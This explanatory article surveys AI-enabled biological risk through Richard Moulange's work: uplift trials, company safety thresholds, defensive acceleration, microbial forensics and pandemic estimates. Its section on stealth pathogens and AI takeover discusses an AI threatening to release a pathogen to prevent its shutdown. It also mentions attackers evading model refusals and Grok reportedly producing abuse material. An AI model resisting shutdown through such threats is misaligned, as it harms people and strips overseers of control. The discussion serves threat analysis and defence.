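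Uplift trials come closer to real use. Usually, one group has internet search, another also has an LLM, and both write plans for experts to score. Moulange's main evidence for the forecast comes from Anthropic's trials with PhD-level participants. By his account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no clear advantage in early 2025, Claude Opus 4 gave some, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a large one at the end of the year. He said the last result "almost breached" the company's threshold for critical uplift, but also that it appears just above the danger line on Anthropic's graph, so it is unclear whether the result crossed the threshold. He noted that the trials were small because few people with PhDs are available to take part.

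How much LLMs help novices depends on the kind of work. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 153 people attempted laboratory tasks that stood in for parts of a virology project. Access to LLMs from mid-2025 did not significantly improve their ability to complete the tasks, although those with access made modestly more progress on intermediate steps. But a 2026 study with eight sets of computer-based biology tasks found that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

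Moulange thinks the forecast "has broadly been borne out". The trials with PhD-level participants and the laboratory trial fit it, but the large gain for novices on computer-based tasks fits less well. A proper test would compare novices with experts on the same tasks using the same recent model, and none of these studies does that. An earlier OpenAI trial recruited both 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates, but it used GPT-4 and found no significant uplift. There is also much less public evidence about groups, which are two of the three middle classes, and Moulange pointed out that a terrorist organisation is unlikely to take part in a randomised trial.

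### Company thresholds centred on novices

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which commit them to stronger safeguards once a model passes a set threshold of danger. In many of these frameworks, a model passes the biology threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice build a known biological threat. Moulange credits the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, with getting companies to agree on a threshold at all, but he has "always been a bit unsatisfied" with this one.

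The companies said they tested novices because novices have the most to learn and so would gain first. CLTR had argued in 2024 that novices would not necessarily gain first. Moulange suspects that convenience also played a part, since undergraduates are cheaper and easier to recruit than professors. He wants companies to keep testing novices but to test experts as well.

His objection matters most if experts do gain first. A company that waits for evidence about novices would then strengthen its safeguards only after its model had begun to help more capable people. Several companies acted before they had such evidence, because they could not rule out that their models had passed the threshold. That caution reduces the delay but does not remove it. A company can also be reasonably confident that its model gives novices little help in the laboratory and still know very little about how much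 it helps a trained virologist.

In a related criticism, Zhang says developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague or unstated, and wants them to specify the attacker before running a test. This matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

### The sceptical case

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, argued that the evidence did not support the popular concern. Their employers included the AI companies Cohere and Mistral, universities, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London. They examined four early studies of LLMs. In the first, students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The researchers found the results alarming but had no comparison group using only the internet. RAND's study of 45 people and the OpenAI trial both had such a group, and neither found a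 significant difference. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not give enough detail to judge the result.

They also argued that information is only an early part of the risk chain. An attacker still needs equipment, materials and laboratory skill, and no study had linked better information to success at the later steps. They thought biological tools were too unreliable to be much of a danger yet. Even AlphaFold's predictions worked less well in drug design than structures measured by experiment.

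These were fair criticisms of the research available in 2024. But studies that small could easily miss a moderate effect, so they were weak evidence that there was none. Peppin and colleagues did not claim that future models would be safe. They also recommended analysing the whole risk chain and paying more attention to models made for biology, both of which were close to CLTR's own approach.

The Virology Capabilities Test, the trials with PhD-level participants and the 4.16-fold gain came later, with better models, and have weakened their case on information and planning. Their doubts about biological tools have also become less convincing. In 2025 researchers used the Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of the viruses worked in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues note that no published study has done the same for a new human pathogen, a much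 harder task.

Their point about laboratory work has held up better. Qureshi and colleagues reply that tools can matter without helping with every step, and cite Sandberg and Nelson's argument that making several steps easier effectively shortens the process. That is right, but it gives little reason for alarm about people who still cannot do the physical work. The trial with 153 participants is the best evidence that many novices cannot, though it tested models from mid-2025, and newer models have since surpassed them.

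## Biodefence, public advice and the move to government

In the autumn of 2025 Moulange wrote three posts on his blog, *Securing the Interface*, during *Asterisk*'s AI blogging fellowship. The first was about AI agents that design biological tools, the second about defensive acceleration, and the third, which he later expanded into a report, about projects he wanted governments to support. He told 80,000 Hours that he wrote the posts partly because everyone was calling defensive acceleration important but nobody was explaining how to do it.

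### Agents that build biological tools

An AI agent is an LLM connected to other software so it can plan a task and carry out many steps with little supervision. Programmers who need a function now ask a coding agent for it instead of waiting for an academic to publish it. Moulange expects biologists to do the same, so he doubts that safeguards on individual tools will be enough.

Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that agents are also blurring Sandbrink's distinction between LLMs and biological tools, because a coding agent could help someone modify or build a harmful biological tool. Until recently, poor software gave some accidental protection against misuse. Moulange complained in his second post that it can take a vaccine developer a month to start using a badly documented tool. An agent that makes such tools easier to use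 helps attackers as well as vaccine developers.

RAND has tested the first steps. One part of its study tests whether LLMs can choose the right biological tool for a task. The other tests whether they can navigate the code of two tools, one of them ESM3, work out what information they need and perform basic operations. RAND calls these toy tasks. Success would show that an agent can operate a tool, which falls far short of producing a design that works in a laboratory.

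In January 2026 Moulange said he had not yet seen companies, governments or civil society discuss the problem in depth. The Frontier Model Forum has since published an issue brief on it, which covers agents that create tools as well as agents that use them. The brief concentrates on tools that materially help with biological design or planning experiments, since many others carry less risk.

### Defensive acceleration in three stages

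The second post's slogan goes back to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In *d/acc* (2025), he recalls an essay from about a year earlier that combined enthusiasm for technology with a fear that superintelligent AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity. He wanted people to speed up technology selectively, favouring what helps them defend themselves over what helps them do harm. He also wanted the result to be decentralised and democratic. Moulange's version relies much more on governments and their defence laboratories.

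The British technology investor Matt Clifford has promoted the idea in the UK. Moulange recommended Clifford's essay on it but thought it gave governments and funders little guidance on what to do. He proposed three stages:

1. Choose a field that matters strategically, and identify technologies in it that probably favour defence.
2. Develop some of those technologies sooner, faster or further than technologies that favour attackers or neither side.
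3. Plan in advance how defenders will benefit from the technology, and carry out the plan once it exists.

He chose chemical and biological defence for the first stage. It is the field he knows best, and the UK's Strategic Defence Review had described research on it as urgent and essential.

### Why biology favours attackers

The second stage is difficult because, in Moulange's view, harming people with biology takes much less effort than protecting them. He relied on a RAND paper that identifies five asymmetries between attackers and defenders. Four favour the attacker:

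- Speed. A pathogen copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and distribute it.
- Cost. A single vial of something dangerous is much cheaper than billions of vaccine doses.
- Choice. An attacker needs only one of more than 1,500 known pathogens that infect humans, and defenders have to prepare for all of them.
- Failure. An attacker can keep trying until somebody catches or deters them, but defenders cannot afford to let one pandemic attack through.

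The fifth favours defenders, who have more money, better facilities and the freedom to work mostly in the open. Attackers have to hide.

A hypothetical example shows how much the asymmetry of failure matters. Suppose defences stop 95% of attempts, each independently of the others. The chance of stopping 20 attempts in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Defences that stopped 99% would raise that chance to 82%. Keeping the rate at 95% but cutting the number of attempts from 20 to four would raise it to 81%. Deterring attackers can therefore be worth as much as a large improvement in defences, which helps to explain why Moulange emphasises it so much.

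Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who works on biosecurity at the funder Coefficient Giving, disagrees that biology has to favour attackers. He argues that a pathogen must physically travel from one person to the next, and that masks and cleaner indoor air can stop it. Moulange, whose employer receives some of its funding from Coefficient Giving, said he was partly persuaded. He called changes to buildings the strongest counterargument, but said that refitting every building in the world would be expensive, which is another example of the asymmetry of cost. Snyder-Beattie has the stronger argument on speed and choice, at least for airborne diseases, because builders can do the work before an attack and clean air protects people whichever airborne pathogen the attacker picks.

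### Neutral and defensive technologies

Moulange argues that if attackers start with an advantage, a technology that helps both sides equally is not good enough. His example is protein design, which scientists can use to make a protein that inhibits a disease or, about as easily, one that makes it worse. Better protein design improves both vaccines and weapons, so attackers keep their advantages in speed and cost.

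Moulange considers microbial forensics defensive and wrote that its methods give attackers no advantage. It involves analysing a biological sample to find out whether somebody engineered it and, if possible, which region or laboratory it came from. A government with evidence good enough for a court could punish the people responsible, which would make others more cautious about attacking.

Moulange recommended using two questions from Jason Matheny, the chief executive of RAND, to sort technologies before anyone builds them. How long would a major rival state take to turn the technology into a weapon after learning about it? How long would a terrorist group with the resources of al-Qaeda in the early 2000s take?

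The categories are less tidy than the post suggests. In the interview, Wiblin pointed out that software able to recognise dangerous DNA would also be useful to an attacker. Moulange agreed that the software itself is neutral, but said that the system around it, which checks orders and reports suspicious customers, favours defence. His answer is reasonable, but it means that funders classifying a technology have to consider who will control it and what institutions will use it, as well as what it does. Protein design is an example, since David Baker's laboratory, one of the field's leading centres, also works on the broad vaccines that Moulange wants.

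Wiblin also doubted that anyone could trace a pathogen designed by AI, since people cannot reliably tell which student essays AI wrote. Moulange replied that establishing whether a pathogen is engineered is a separate forensic task from identifying who made it. He thinks forensic scientists will still be able to tell that a pathogen is engineered if its design is very unlike anything in nature. Intelligence agencies could then narrow the list of suspects, since the US State Department publicly accuses only a few countries of pursuing biological weapons.

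His model is the Salisbury poisoning of 2018. Scientists at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, analysed the nerve agent, and Prime Minister Theresa May was able to blame Russia in Parliament. COVID-19 is his example of failure, because US intelligence agencies publicly disagreed about where the virus came from. He also worries that states will act through proxies or try to frame others. Forensics will deter a government only if that government expects investigators to uncover such deception, and it will do little to deter a person who does not care about being caught.

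### Getting the technology to defenders

Moulange thinks people neglect the third stage most, and wrote that "the tool isn't the defence". He had read too many papers in which researchers promised to speed up vaccine development but gave no sign of having consulted vaccine developers. The researchers needed to find out whether those developers knew about the tool, wanted it, and thought it was better than what they had.

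A company has to ask such questions because customers will not pay for something useless, so Moulange wanted more start-ups and fewer student projects left online with a single entry. For work that must stay secret, he wanted funders to confirm demand in advance, give users early prototypes and measure the benefit, ideally in trials with expert defenders.

He also wanted defenders to have new AI models before anyone else. Most of the world, including any attackers, gets a new model at the same time. Some defenders get it later because government computer systems are slow to change. Even among the academics he knew who used AI, most had no paid subscription and went without reasoning models for months until OpenAI released GPT-5.

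Moulange wanted people on classified projects in national biodefence laboratories to have the kind of access that Google DeepMind gives trusted academics. OpenAI had warned in June 2025 that its coming models could help novices make biological weapons if safeguards failed, and said it would work to give vetted institutions more helpful versions. By October, he wrote, many of his colleagues in pandemic preparedness had yet to benefit from any company's programme.

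### Central planning and slow procurement

Moulange acknowledged two weaknesses in his plan. He called the objection that central planning is difficult "very reasonable" but set it aside. He also admitted to passing quickly over how to turn a prototype into something people can use at scale, which he considers a particular problem in the UK.

The objection about planning is serious, because officials would have to judge which side a technology will help before it is built. Relying on paying customers, as Moulange prefers, would reduce the officials' role, but it works least well for the products he most wants. He told 80,000 Hours that the only buyer of a biosecurity product is often a government that hopes never to use it. Even a large company may drop a useful project. He cited GlaxoSmithKline, which spent 24 years on a tuberculosis vaccine and then largely shelved it in favour of a shingles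 vaccine based on the same technology.

One way round the problem is to start with products that are useful every day, which are easier to sell than protective masks for a stockpile. Disease surveillance is a good candidate, as Moulange noted, because health services can use it to track influenza and COVID-19 all year.

Slow procurement could cancel the benefit of early access. If a company offers a defence laboratory a model three months before public release, but the laboratory takes six months to approve it, its scientists will start using the model three months after the public can. Governments therefore have to change their own procurement rules before early access is of much use.

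### The priority projects

The third post lists 15 projects. Moulange said in the interview that the world would need nearly all of them, but he singled out forensics and metagenomic surveillance. Metagenomic surveillance reads the genetic material of many kinds of organism at once, in samples from sewage or aircraft. Because it isn't limited to testing for particular diseases, it can detect a pathogen that nobody has seen before.

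He was also enthusiastic about vaccines that work against a whole group of related viruses. Such a vaccine usually protects less well against any one virus than a vaccine made for it. But a government could stockpile it, or give it in advance to the armed forces and to people who deliver food and medicine, so that society keeps functioning while scientists develop something better. The mpox outbreak is a partial precedent, because governments responded with stocks of smallpox vaccine.

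Wiblin objected that a capable attacker would look for a virus the vaccine did not cover. Moulange answered that only 26 families of virus are known to infect humans, so a vaccine that covered an entire family would remove many of the attacker's options. He is not a vaccine specialist and relied on specialists' view that the technology is now promising. Some candidates had reached phase two clinical trials, and he thought one might be in phase three. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report published in July, says that a Cambridge team has since developed the first vaccine designed entirely by AI. It is meant to protect against whole viral families, beginning with coronaviruses.

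Preparing vaccines early also avoids a limit on how much AI can help in a crisis. By Moulange's account, scientists designed the Oxford–AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine in about a week, perhaps in a weekend, but manufacturing and safety trials took about nine months, so faster design would have saved a few days at most. A broad vaccine can go through its trials before an outbreak.

They also discussed screening orders for synthetic DNA. A cost-benefit analysis from CLTR found that a legal requirement to screen would be worthwhile even if only the UK adopted it. Moulange was not an author, but Wiblin's wife was, and Wiblin had said this conflict of interest would probably make him harder on CLTR's papers. He pressed the point that a determined customer could order from abroad. Moulange replied that the analysis already assumed mandatory UK screening would catch only a small share of malicious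 orders. Wiblin described the UK-only result as a closer call, possibly within the margin of error.

### Estimates of catastrophe

Moulange also contributed to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI by experts from many countries. In the interview of 16 January 2026, Wiblin said Moulange's contribution was on biological catastrophes that AI might enable.

When asked which catastrophes were most likely, Moulange named three. One was a respiratory virus that spreads faster than COVID-19 or, above all, kills a far larger share of the people it infects. Another was mirror bacteria, which people often estimate are at least ten years away, though the geneticist George Church fears that AI could bring them sooner. Moulange wanted AI companies to block all help with making them, because he saw no worthwhile research that this would harm. The third was "Disease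 X", a threat that nobody has yet imagined. He admitted that such warnings are easy to make, but pointed out that hardly anyone had taken mirror bacteria seriously until about ten years ago.

He put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1–2%. He advised listeners not to rely on his opinion alone, and cited a 2025 exercise in which the Forecasting Research Institute consulted specialists in biosecurity and AI. He said they also estimated about 1–2%, and that their figure would have been lower without AI.

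The two figures may not measure the same thing. As Moulange described it, the experts' number sounds like a total risk that AI had increased, while his own covers only pandemics that AI enables. If the experts thought the risk was 1.5% with AI and would have been 0.5% without it, AI would account for one percentage point. Moulange did not say how many deaths would count as a pandemic, or how much help from AI would make one "AI-enabled". One year without such a pandemic is almost no evidence for or against his estimate, because a yearly risk of 1–2% implies no such pandemic in 98 or 99 years out of every hundred. But if the risk stayed at that level for ten years, the chance of at least one would be about 10% to 18%, and Moulange expects the yearly risk to rise.

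### Stealth pathogens and AI takeover

Wiblin noticed that Moulange had left out "stealth" pandemics, in which a disease spreads widely before anyone notices symptoms, as HIV did for decades. Moulange counted them as a kind of viral pandemic and kept them on his list of concerns. But he was sceptical of a story that he thinks appears too often in writing on AI safety, in which a superintelligent AI releases a pathogen that infects everyone unnoticed and then, months later, kills them all at once. He did not know whether this was possible, and he was equally wary of people who confidently say it is not.

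More broadly, he complained that these stories skip the practical steps. Even a superintelligence would need DNA, laboratory equipment and people to use it, and each of these gives defenders a chance to intervene. He warned that careless versions of the argument put off government specialists who have studied real weapons programmes for decades.

He did take seriously the possibility that an AI system might use biological weapons against people. It could try to kill them directly, weaken their response to some other attack, or threaten to release a pathogen if anyone tried to shut it down. The threat would be credible partly because the AI could not catch the disease. Some AI safety researchers conclude that defences against disease are pointless because a powerful enough AI would find a way round them. Wiblin and Moulange agreed that whether this is true depends on how quickly AI improves.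 If it gains abilities gradually, each extra obstacle makes an attack less likely to succeed and so less attractive to the AI.

### Chemical weapons and emergency powers

Moulange expects people to use AI in a chemical attack before they use it in a biological one. Chemical agents are simpler to make than living ones, and terrorists have tried to use them much more often. Also, more people want to kill a particular person than want to start a pandemic.

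He nevertheless thought AI companies paid too little attention to chemical weapons. Several promise to prevent both chemical and biological attacks but test their models only for biological risks. He said Anthropic does not test for chemical risks but does monitor its users for them. He wanted companies to publish what they learn from such monitoring, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do about twice a year for cyberattacks. Chemical and biological attackers both have to hide their plans and get around a model's refusals, so defenders could learn about biological attacks from attempts at chemical ones.

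This is a practical way to get evidence in a field that has very little, though attackers might also learn from a detailed public report. Moulange accepted that companies might already be sharing such information privately. If they were, he wanted it to reach government AI security institutes and the outside experts who design tests for the companies.

The interview took place during a dispute over Grok, the AI model on the social network X. According to Moulange, the model was repeatedly producing child sexual abuse material. The UK Government was struggling to find a legal power to intervene. Wiblin asked whether ministers would have the same difficulty after a biological near miss. Moulange cited a review in which his CLTR colleagues examined the laws then available to the UK in an AI emergency and found almost none of them relevant.

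He wanted the UK to concentrate on emergency powers rather than copy rules that already exist in California, New York and the European Union. He thought these powers would add something those laws lack and burden companies less in normal times. He did not specify what ministers should be able to order. A power to suspend a hosted service could work quickly, but it would do little about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

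### Secondment to the UK Government

After recording the interview, Moulange went on secondment to the UK Government. In his announcement, Wiblin doesn't give a department or job title, and stresses that the views in the interview are Moulange's own. CLTR's biosecurity unit already worked closely with the Government, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter about organisations working on global catastrophic biological risks.

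Government policy in 2026 has much in common with his proposals. In its July progress report, the UK Government said it had held its first computer-based exercise in detecting genetic engineering and had expanded metagenomic surveillance. It also promised to speed up defences against biological threats that involve AI. Its *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) invite companies to offer forensic technology and AI for developing diagnostics, treatments and vaccines.

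There is no public evidence that Moulange was responsible for any of this. Stronger microbial forensics was already an aim of the underlying strategy, which the Government published in 2023, two years before his posts on defensive acceleration.
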